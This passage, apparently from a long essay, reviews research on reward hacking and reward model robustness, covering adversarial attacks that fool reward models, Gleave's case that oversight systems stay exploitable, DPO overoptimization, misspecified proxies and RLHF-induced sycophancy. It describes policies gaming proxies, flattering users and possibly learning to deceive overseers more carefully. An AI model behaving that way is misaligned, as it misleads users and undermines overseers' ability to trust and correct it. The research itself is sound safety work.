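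GPT-4 judged which programs had gamed their tests, and GPT-4o made the overall comparisons. The evaluation also used hidden programming tests, which need no judge. On these tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 38.4 percent of problems with the Auditor, 37.3 percent with Adv-RM and 37.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The Auditor therefore improved measured programming ability by about one percentage point, however much it reduced gaming.

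In a related approach, *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards gaming, so that developers can drop, subtract, or cap the second part.

### Making the policy cautious

Liu and colleagues keep the proxy fixed and optimize the policy for the worst-case true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. In effect, the policy maximizes its proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty's strength is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 2.3 when r is 0.4.

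Developers therefore have to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.9 for a simulation of glucose monitoring and 0.4 for a language model. At a correlation of 0.4, if proxy scores are normally distributed, their theorem guarantees an improvement of only 0.11 standard deviations for best-of-2 sampling and none for best-of-4.

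In the language model test, a model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. An ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and did worse than Liu and colleagues' method in the worst case. The worst-case result is expected, since their method optimizes for it. They describe their policies as competitive with the alternatives on the true reward.

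The method also relies on its own learned component, a neural network that estimates how much more often the new policy does something than the reference policy did. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method had trained this network too little, and its policies still reached situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the network longer largely fixed this in some environments. Because the method doesn't change the reward model, developers could combine it with a hardened reward model.

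### How to test a defence

Nicholas Carlini, one of the four researchers behind the 2021 agenda, has spent much of his career breaking defences against adversarial examples. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he broke one that had appeared at a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92 percent accurate on ordinary pictures. When he ran the attack that came with the paper, accuracy went up, which suggested that the attack was faulty. He changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy dropped to 5 percent.

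A failed attack may thus reflect the attack's weakness more than the defence's strength. Adv-RM's attacker stopped succeeding after two rounds, which could mean that the reward model had become robust, or that this attacker, with this second reward model, could not find the remaining exploits. Tamber and colleagues handled this better by also testing an attack that they had left out of training, which succeeded 97 percent of the time.

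*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer accuracy test. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, while answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. The gibberish beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6 and 100 percent of cases. Random strings scored below zero and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model did not give high scores to all gibberish. The paper did not test adversarially trained reward models, but it suggests such training as future work. Adv-RM trains on mostly readable text, so it is an open question whether its reward models would resist this attack.

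Zhang and colleagues ran their attack without a KL penalty, so this gibberish, like the string Kwa and colleagues found, matters less for training than it might seem.

Carlini warned more broadly that researchers should avoid problems that contain the whole adversarial-example problem, because then "you're going to lose." By his account, almost 10,000 papers had produced little progress on small changes to images, and the best results had levelled off after 2020. His warning applies to the ambitious reading of the agenda but mostly not to the modest one, in which the goal is only to reduce gaming.

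A defence for reward models needs two kinds of test. One is a long training run that pushes the policy well past the usual stopping point, with people or an exact checker judging its answers. This directly measures what developers care about, but only for the optimizer used in that run. The other is a new attack by someone who knows how the defence works. Carlini argues for testing the worst case because a failure that an adversary can't produce on purpose won't happen by accident either.

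He also thinks the second kind of test is much harder for language models than for images. He said he could check an image defence in about two days, but he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model, because nobody can write down a formula for a harmful answer. Reward models fall in between, because an attacker can search automatically using the model's scores, but somebody still has to confirm that a high-scoring answer is bad. Of the adversarial training experiments above, only Bukharin and colleagues used people to check this, and those people judged the attacks on the original reward models, not the answers of the policies trained on the hardened ones.

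## Is a robust reward model needed if feedback keeps coming?

Researchers have mostly attacked finished reward models, but developers can keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues usually did this in 2017, and their Pong agent never tried to score in a run where they collected all the comparisons early. If people keep judging the policy's current outputs, they may correct each loophole soon after the policy finds it, and developers may not need to make the reward model robust beforehand.

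### The case that overseers will stay exploitable

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of FAR AI extended the worry about reward models to nearly every plan for aligning advanced AI. He distinguished the *main* system, which will act in the world, from *helper* systems, such as reward models, which train or check it. Most plans rely on helpers, and his best guess was that a moderately well-resourced attacker could fool any network of the time that did something non-trivial. If so, a plan is in trouble wherever the main system can fool its helper and has an incentive to.

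Gleave rated five approaches on this basis and called the ratings subjective:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
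| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In *scalable oversight*, AI systems help people judge work that people can't judge alone, for example by debating each other. It gives the main system as much incentive to fool its helper as RLHF does, because both train the main system to get a better score from the helper. Imitation learning trains a system to copy examples, so the system gains nothing by fooling a helper, but it also ends up at roughly human level. *Iterated distillation and amplification* starts with a system that imitates people and strengthens it by letting it question copies of itself. The system has no reason to ask its copies misleading questions, though it is well placed to find some. An auditing tool only inspects the main system, but a developer who changes the training whenever the tool raises an alarm is still optimizing slightly against the tool.

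Some of the evidence that helpers will stay vulnerable to attack comes from image classifiers. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, could guarantee the right label for 77.8 percent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, if the attacker's changes were tiny. With changes three times as large, which people still can't see, the figure was 54.6 percent. That is lower than the 62 percent of unaltered photographs that an ordinary network from 2012 labelled correctly.

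Gleave gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, 45 percent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 percent that they never would. By "solved" he meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He therefore preferred what he called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when a helper has been fooled. He compared this to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also limit what each program is allowed to do. For instance, developers might use several helpers of very different kinds, although attacks on one network often work on others too.

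### Staying accurate near the current policy

A critic replied in the online discussion of the essay that standard RLHF needs much less than a robust reward model. Developers want the policy, and the reward model is just a way to train it. So the reward model only has to rank the current policy's likely answers well, and its mistakes on other answers do no harm. When the policy starts exploiting a loophole in the reward model, raters see the resulting answers and mark them down, and the next reward model stops rewarding them. Other loopholes remain, but the policy doesn't optimize against any one reward model for long enough to find them.

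Continued feedback makes the condition behind the 2ε bound easier to meet. If new labels arrive often and a KL penalty keeps each step short, the optimizer can reach far fewer answers in each round, and the reward model has to be accurate only on those.

On this view, a fragile reward model requires extra labels but does not make training less safe. The critic expected this requirement to shrink, because larger models seem to learn from fewer labels and companies have strong commercial reasons to use labels efficiently. The argument assumes that raters recognise bad answers, and the critic accepted that condition.

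### What more rounds of feedback would add

Gao and colleagues had already worked out what repeated feedback should achieve if their formula for reinforcement learning holds. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d from its starting point, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The developers divide this into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and adds

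(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold score. Adding up k such rounds gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, the gain is β · d · log k. For illustration, let α be 1, β be 0.4 and d be 10:

| Rounds | KL divergence in each round (nats) | Gain in each round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
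| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 12.8 |

The first row is an unfair comparison, since nobody with one reward model should optimize that far. The gold score in a single round peaks at about 1.8, when d is 4.5. Five rounds still score four times as high as a single round stopped at that peak.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test. The first is that distances add across rounds, so that five rounds of 4 nats each leave the policy 100 nats from its starting point, whereas adding the divergences would give 20. They based this on how KL divergence grew during their training runs. The second is that α and β stay the same in every round. A constant α means that the tenth round has as much room for improvement as the first, which can't go on forever. A gain of 7.2 standard deviations is probably far too high for any real task. A constant β means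 that each new reward model is as reliable around the new policy as the first one was around the old policy, which presumably requires as many fresh labels every time. Splitting a fixed stock of labels among more and more rounds would not work, since reward models in the same experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The formula is unreliable at small distances, so it must also fail when the rounds become very short. In the last row of the table, the fragile reward model reaches 12.8, but a reward model with a β of zero, which never leads to overoptimization, would reach only 10.

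For longer rounds, the formula can be used to estimate how many rounds a more robust reward model saves. A reward model with half the β achieves in one round what the fragile one achieves in √d rounds, or about three when d is 10. Developers who prefer fragile reward models can keep every round at the same safe length and run more of them, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the distance. This is the critic's position, and the amount of labelling looks manageable, but the calculation assumes a constant β, which a sceptic would dispute.

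### When fresh labels may not be enough

In his answers, the essay's author conceded that for ordinary RLHF with regular human labels, poor robustness mostly means needing more labels, though he doubted that the cost would stay modest. At worst, he thought, the policy would jump from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not dangerous.

If the reward model learns to recognise a whole family of exploits when raters mark down one of them, the number of labels needed grows roughly linearly. If it learns only about the particular answers raters saw, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly. Repeated feedback is a form of adversarial training, and there is no obvious reason it should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which has improved networks without making them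 secure.

Later experiments gave mixed results. The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained stopped succeeding after two small rounds of corrections, which suggests that corrections generalize. But the reward models that Tamber and colleagues hardened still failed nearly every time against a kind of attack left out of their training. The first result is probably the better guide to ordinary training, because a policy tends to repeat a few fluent tricks rather than try every possible edit. Neither experiment measured how many labels a long training run would need.

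The author's second answer was about tasks beyond human ability. At present RLHF mostly brings out what the language model already learned from human text, which takes little optimization. To do a task much better than the people who wrote that text, the policy would need far more reinforcement learning, and people could not label answers fast enough to keep up. Developers would then rely on the reward model for longer stretches without new labels, and the policy would exploit it. The critic doubted this, arguing that a model that predicts the writing of many skilled people may need to be more capable than any of them, so a small amount of RLHF might be enough to reach superhuman performance.

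People may also be unable to judge such work at all. The correction loop then has no reliable source of labels, and a second AI system has to supply them. The critic thought the same argument about labels would cover debate and similar schemes. The author disagreed, though he allowed that an overseer might learn to answer "I don't know" to inputs designed to fool it. The overseer would have to detect such inputs, which is also an unsolved problem but may be easier than judging them correctly.

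His third answer, which he called his central concern, was that rewarding bad behaviour even once might do lasting damage. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to deceptive answers for a while before raters notice. By then the policy has learned something about deceiving its overseer, and later corrections might remove this or might teach it to deceive more carefully. The critic saw little reason to expect this, because a policy that exploits its reward model usually just produces worse answers. That happens early and without much cleverness, and companies want to fix it because it makes their product worse.

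An example in Gleave's essay fits the critic's side. A self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and 3 points for circling the block if someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. It also deducts 10 points for a crash, so the flaw wastes the passenger's time without hurting anyone.

Nobody has settled whether a corrected policy retains anything harmful, but developers can reduce the risk. They can train the policy against the current reward model, collect human judgements of the result, and then return the policy to its earlier state before training again with the corrected reward model. The policy they keep has never earned a reward for an exploit that the raters caught. The method wastes computation because developers discard a training run every time. One suggestion is to measure that waste to estimate how much of a practical problem poor robustness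 is.

The disagreement also depends on whether feedback actually keeps coming. Collecting it is slow, and the author remarked that developers seemed to collect as little as possible. In the rubric experiments of 2026, a language model did the judging during training and no human corrected it, so the critic's argument offers no reassurance about such runs.

### Direct preference optimization

The critic also pointed out that developers can skip the reward model. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The method inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) and τ is the price of the penalty. Solving for the score gives

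r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

so every policy implies a score for every answer. The constant is the same for all answers to a question, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. Suppose τ is 1, and the policy writes answer a four times as often as the starting policy did and answer b half as often. The implied scores differ by log 8, or about 2.1, which corresponds to an 89 percent chance that a judge prefers a. DPO adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

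The critic expected this to remove the robustness problem. The essay suggested that it might only hide the problem, since DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, and later evidence supports this view. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of τ. DPO's loss keeps falling slightly as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, while IPO aims for a gap of fixed size and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the data set.

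For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and fell. When τ allowed the policy to move far, most policies were at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as they saw the rest. IPO was less prone to this than the other two. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the hump is clear but the data don't settle which formula describes it.

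This is a little strange, because there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. The training loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two answers in a pair have changed relative to each other. The policy can therefore fit a comparison by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability has to go to texts that nobody judged. Several groups have seen the probability of both answers fall during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved with some of this fall but got worse beyond a certain point.

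Policies also relied on length, a familiar shortcut, and did so more when they were smaller or when τ kept them close to the starting point. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the hump. Among policies of the same size, how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted the recorded choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, which is more evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

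All the main results use a language model as the judge, so they can't show whether people would have seen the same decline. The experiments trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and nobody labelled the new policy's answers. DPO without fresh labels therefore lacks the safeguard the critic's main argument relies on. Developers could run DPO in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time, and it would probably need them for the same reason RLHF does.

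### Does robustness come with scale?

If larger models become robust without special effort, developers may need neither adversarial training nor a constant supply of labels. The critic expected something close to this, but Gleave doubted it, mainly because of evidence from the board game Go.

In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent used less than 14 percent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. The same exploit worked against two other strong programs, and researchers at DeepMind separately found ways to beat their own copy of AlphaZero. These weaknesses are surprising because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent, and KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move, which ought to catch some of its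 network's errors. More search made the attack harder, but the attack still worked when the search was far deeper than superhuman play requires.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the rules of Go supplied a perfect label at the end of every game, so neither the number of labels nor their accuracy was the problem. It became superhuman in the positions that its own play produced but stayed weak in positions that its own play rarely reached. This is consistent with the critic's claim, which was only that a reward model can be accurate near the current policy. But freezing a reward model and training a policy against it for a long time creates roughly the same problem, because the policy can move to outputs where the reward model is inaccurate.

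Scale improves robustness to some extent. Gleave acknowledged that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust, and that in one study deeper networks withstood attacks better while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. He wanted researchers to measure whether robustness improves as fast as general ability. If it improves more slowly, the gap between a system's usual performance and its performance under attack will widen as models grow.

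Gao and colleagues had made part of such a measurement for reward models, finding that β fell smoothly as the models grew. Modest reductions in β are valuable. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. In DPO, where the policy also serves as the reward model, Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, while their largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. The 2026 experiments with language models as judges mostly had similar results.

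Results from deliberate attacks are less encouraging. The largest published reward model that Bukharin and colleagues attacked was more than twelve times the size of the smallest, and it still failed most of the time, though the models came from different developers and so differed in more than size. The evidence so far suggests that scale reduces the errors a policy finds by chance in ordinary training much more than it reduces the errors a deliberate attacker can find. How reassuring that is depends on whether policies continue to find errors only by chance.

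## What if the proxy is robust but the target is wrong?

Larger reward models, adversarial training and new comparisons all bring a reward model's scores closer to the labels, but none of them changes which outputs get good labels. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their 2022 study is that it measures only the overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the reward model and the labels. A mismatch between the labels and what people intend can cause further overoptimization.

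The target can differ from what people want for reasons that range from the mundane to the philosophical. Raters may choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, as when an evaluator approved a robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and seemed to be grasping it. A more philosophical problem is how to work out what people prefer when they don't behave rationally.

### A perfect proxy for the wrong target

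Suppose a policy can put ten units of effort into an answer, with a units going to making it clear and b units to checking that it is true. The answer's real value is √a + √b, so both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. Raters can see whether the answer is clear but not how carefully the policy checked it, so their labels reward only √a. Suppose also that the reward model reproduces these labels without error on every possible answer, which no real reward model does.

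| Effort on clarity (a) | Effort on checking (b) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A policy that starts with an even split and maximizes the proxy ends up in the last row. Its proxy score rises from 2.24 to 3.16 while the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of that loss comes from moving the last unit away from checking, which lowers the true value by 0.84. Moving the first four units lowers it by 0.47 in total.

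If the policy starts in the first row instead, the true value rises, peaks and falls, as the gold scores did in 2022. So a developer can't tell from a curve of this shape whether the reward model or the labels are at fault. In this example the reward model's error, the ε of the earlier bound, is zero, and the whole loss comes from the labels. An attacker who searched this reward model for errors would find none, and adversarial training would have nothing to correct.

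### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general version of this problem. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person values all of them, but resources are too limited to raise them all at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

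Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

In the model's main example, a system recommends content, and its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The same happens with any other pair, so choosing the two attributes more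 carefully doesn't help.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or become undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, true utility eventually drops below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns contribute to this, because each further gain on the measured attributes is worth less but still uses resources.

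Gao and colleagues see a resemblance between this model and how their reward models failed on unfamiliar answers, but the two cases need different remedies. In their 2022 experiments, the labels reflected everything the gold model rewarded, and a better reward model could have learned more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has exact access to its proxy and still does harm, because the proxy leaves out attributes that matter.

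The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this second theorem explains less than it seems to. It guarantees a loss only if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough, which may not be possible in practice. In the effort example, nobody can do less than no checking, so the loss stops at 1.31. The theorem's main condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

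Neth proposes two simpler conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every optimal feasible state has at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches an optimal state. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state that minimizes it is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

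In the effort example, Minimal Balance always holds, because the best split is 5 and 5, but whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. A policy that now spends only 2 of the 10 available units on each task produces a true value of 2.83, and maximizing the proxy raises it to 3.16. If the policy already spends 2.5 units on each, maximizing the proxy leaves the true value unchanged, and if it spends more than that, the true value falls. Maximizing a crude measure can therefore help a system that is doing badly but harm one that is already reasonably balanced. Neth adds that these results all concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm occurs.

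### Nine proxies with nothing to harden

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the problem in four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty reward functions by hand. Since these proxies were formulas, they had no learned errors for an optimizer to find, so any harm came from the gap between the formula and the true reward.

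They sorted the faults into three kinds:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy counts the right things but gives one of them too little weight, for example by underpricing hard acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions.
- *Ontological* error: the proxy expresses the same idea through a different quantity, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- *Scope* error: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

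They then made the agents stronger, mostly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew, and for four of these it fell abruptly.

| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing a quantity did more harm here than misweighting one, though nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds. Misweighting could also do harm. In Riverraid, a proxy that undervalued smooth flying did no damage as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained one agent for longer, its true reward rose and then fell.

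In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination. The behaviour changed at a certain network size, and extending the trend from smaller agents would not have predicted the change.

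The epidemic agent's proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, and it counted as a failure only because Pan and colleagues had included political cost in the true reward.

In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall, at about $0.32 a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Liu and colleagues later used the same simulator but reversed the roles, making the patient's cost the proxy and a blood-glucose measure the true reward. Both choices are defensible. A more accurate proxy could not settle which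 measure should be the target, because that depends on whose interests the system should serve and how to weigh them.

Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have exposed most of these faults. Pan and colleagues measured it early in training and for the agent with the highest proxy score. It was lower for that agent but usually still clearly positive. In the four environments they tested, it was negative only where the proxy used speed instead of commuting time.

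Pan and colleagues' result on agent size seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that larger policies exploited a reward model no more than smaller ones did, but the conditions were very different. Gao and colleagues started from language models trained on human demonstrations. Pan and colleagues trained control agents from random starting points, so a larger network could discover strategies that a smaller one could not represent.

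Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that people had already checked. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. On the epidemic task, a detector that averaged the differences scored 45 percent and one that used their range scored 88, so success depended on choosing the right detector in advance. The researchers noted that if developers train an agent to avoid setting off a detector, the detector must be adversarially robust. Robustness is therefore useful even when the target is wrong, because it can protect the detector.

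### When the raters are the weak point

For a language model, the target usually comes from people's judgements, and those can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is an answer's true acceptability, and s is a feature that is rewarded in the preference data despite having no real connection to acceptability. The fraction α measures how well the reward is aligned. The paper gives an example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

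Suppose that on a hard question, a hesitant, correct answer has a q of 1 and an s of 0, while a confident, wrong answer has a q of 0 and an s of 1. If α is 0.4, the correct answer gets a reward of 0.4 and the wrong one gets 0.6. If the starting policy is right 80 percent of the time and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, this 0.2-point gap multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 7.4, so the trained policy is right only 35 percent of the time. On easier questions, where correct answers are also the confident ones, the same reward would look very good.

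The α in this formula is fixed, but real raters can become less accurate as the policy gets better at pleasing them, as they did in the 2024 study of misled evaluators. Optimization therefore causes some of the label error, and a developer who measured that error before training would have underestimated it.

This affects both main defences. Fresh feedback relies on raters marking down each new exploit soon after the policy finds it. If the exploit is to sound right, raters mark it up instead, and more frequent labels teach the reward model the mistake faster. Adversarial training has a similar problem, because someone has to confirm that a high-scoring answer is bad before it can become a correction, and a false answer that convinces the rater passes as good. Adv-RM's attacker might never flag such an answer, since two reward models trained on the same raters' choices would probably agree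 about it.

Sycophancy is a familiar example. Neth treats the sycophancy and deception of chatbots trained with RLHF as proxy failure, and says the chatbots behave this way because "that is what users like". He cites studies from 2024 and 2025 of language models that learn from feedback loops and user reactions. In the 2026 experiments by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning roughly doubled sycophancy, and their Auditor undid most of the increase. But the Auditor learned from more than people's preferences, because its examples of good answers also had to pass a task-specific check that supplied information the preferences lacked.

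These experiments can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the labels and how much from the reward model's mistakes, since a reward model may exaggerate a mild preference for agreement in the labels. Separating the two would require new human judgements of the sycophantic answers, compared with the known facts. If the judges approve of answers they would reject if they knew the facts, the labels are at fault.

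### The dilemma

A proxy is robust only relative to some standard of accuracy, and the 2021 agenda's proposal does not say which. If "robust" means staying accurate about what people truly want, then a robust proxy is safe to optimize almost by definition, as Hendrycks and Mazeika claimed in 2022. But adversarial training needs a correct score for each answer that fools the network, and nobody can supply scores that are correct by that standard.

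The alternative is to measure accuracy against labels that developers can collect, which lets them train for robustness and test it. The guarantee then covers only whether the proxy matches the labels the process would have produced, and those labels may be wrong. The effort example is the extreme case, in which the proxy passes every robustness test and the policy stops checking its facts.

Research on images could mostly avoid this problem because everyone agrees on the label of a slightly altered picture. When the agenda extended adversarial robustness to learned values, there was no longer an agreed right answer. The difficulty lies less in neural networks than in deciding what they should be accurate about.

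Neth finds the same dilemma in decision theory, where a rational agent is supposed to maximize a utility function. A *broad* utility function includes everything that matters, but nobody can write it down and use it. A *narrow* one, such as money or test scores, is usable but fails when someone maximizes it for long enough. He thinks learning people's preferences directly, instead of constructing a proxy, would be no easier, because under the standard theorems this is equivalent to learning their utility functions.

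The dilemma is a matter of degree. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, the labels are almost exactly right, so a reward model that is robust relative to them is worth having. Labels for programs are better when the raters can run the code. Labels for medical advice or political argument are probably much worse. The bound on the loss has one term for the reward model's error and one for the labels' error, and developers can work on both. Hardening the reward model is most useful where its error term is the larger.

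Some methods try to reduce the second term directly. Gao and colleagues mention one, *recursive reward modelling*, as a step towards reducing the gap between labels and intent, though they say it has theoretical limits. In this method, people judge difficult work with the help of AI assistants that they trained on easier work. The labels then depend on networks that can be fooled, so getting better labels partly means making those networks robust.

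### Replies on behalf of the agenda

The simplest reply is that the agenda never proposed robustness as a fix for a wrong target. It proposed value learning to find better objectives and value clarification to correct them when circumstances or moral views change. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explicitly give each method a separate role in dealing with proxy misspecification. They recommend robustness to make value proxies less vulnerable to strong optimizers, anomaly detection to notice gaming, and research on moral decision-making and value clarification to make the proxies represent human values better.

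This describes the agenda fairly, so the dilemma is an objection to the ambitious reading rather than to the whole programme. But it leaves the harder part of the problem to the least developed research. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave value clarification three out of three dots for both importance and neglectedness, but only one for tractability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's most concrete suggestion is an automated *moral parliament*. Several sub-agents, each representing a different ethical outlook or group of stakeholders, would submit decisions, and the system would combine them. A sub-agent that was unsure could ask people for help. They think this would make the system less likely to leave out something important, and that having many sub-agents would make it harder to game. A parliament can still leave out whatever none of its members represents, just as an ensemble of reward models keeps the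 mistakes that all its members share. Neth makes the same point about optimizing several proxies at once.

Another reply is that the system could remain uncertain about its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2017 called *inverse reward design*. The agent treats its reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind when they wrote it, and stays uncertain about what they wanted in other situations. An ordinary agent treats the function as definitive. Pan and colleagues mention an experiment on a ten-by-ten grid in which the method reduced reward hacking caused by an incorrect sensor reading.

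The effort example shows how much such uncertainty could help. Suppose the policy has learned that the labels reward √a, but assigns a 50 percent chance that √b matters just as much and the raters couldn't see it. Maximizing the expected value then means putting 8 units of effort into clarity and 2 into checking. The true value is 4.24, close to the best possible 4.47, compared with 3.16 from trusting the labels. Even if the policy assigns only a 10 percent chance that checking matters, the true value is 3.46. If checking turned out to be worthless, the policy that assigned it a 50 percent chance would have lost only 0.33.

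The weakness is that someone must have listed checking among the things that might matter. A policy that assigns zero probability to checking mattering behaves exactly like the over-confident one. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with a version of their cautious method that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and guards against the worst possible weights. Its worst-case results declined when the evaluation used features unseen in training, such as political cost in the epidemic simulation. The results of the general version, which makes no assumption about features, barely declined. That version relies on staying close to a reference policy, so it is only as safe as that policy.

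Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could change the proxy as the world changes, so that it always counts the attributes where extra resources do the most good. With 1 unit on clarity and 9 on checking, another unit of clarity is worth about three times as much as another unit of checking, so a proxy that counts only clarity works for a while. At 5 and 5 the two are worth the same, and people have to change the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react, each such change is an improvement. They also prove that without the assumption about waste, the safest plan is to switch the robot off immediately.

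They also consider a robot that leaves every unmeasured attribute unchanged. In their model, any gain on the right proxy is then a real gain, and adding regular updates leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the scheme assumes people can measure every feature and how much each one matters in every state, which would leave them little need for a proxy.

The last reply is that a robust proxy makes the remaining error easier to see. When an ordinary reward model leads to a bad answer, developers can't easily tell whether the flaw is in the network or the labels. With a robust one, they know to look at the labels. The failures should also be more systematic. A policy that has stopped checking facts will skip the checks everywhere, so somebody may eventually notice, whereas a network's random errors can look unrelated. The cautious method of Liu and colleagues helps a little in this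 way, because its worst-case weights show developers which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

This argument only partly convinces me. It works for omissions that people can recognise once they look, like the car left on the ramp, but it may be backwards when raters are misled. The exploits that people find in fragile reward models are often obviously absurd, such as gibberish or text without punctuation. A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would give these low scores, and the only exploits left would be the ones its raters approve of.

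### When an imperfect proxy is worth using

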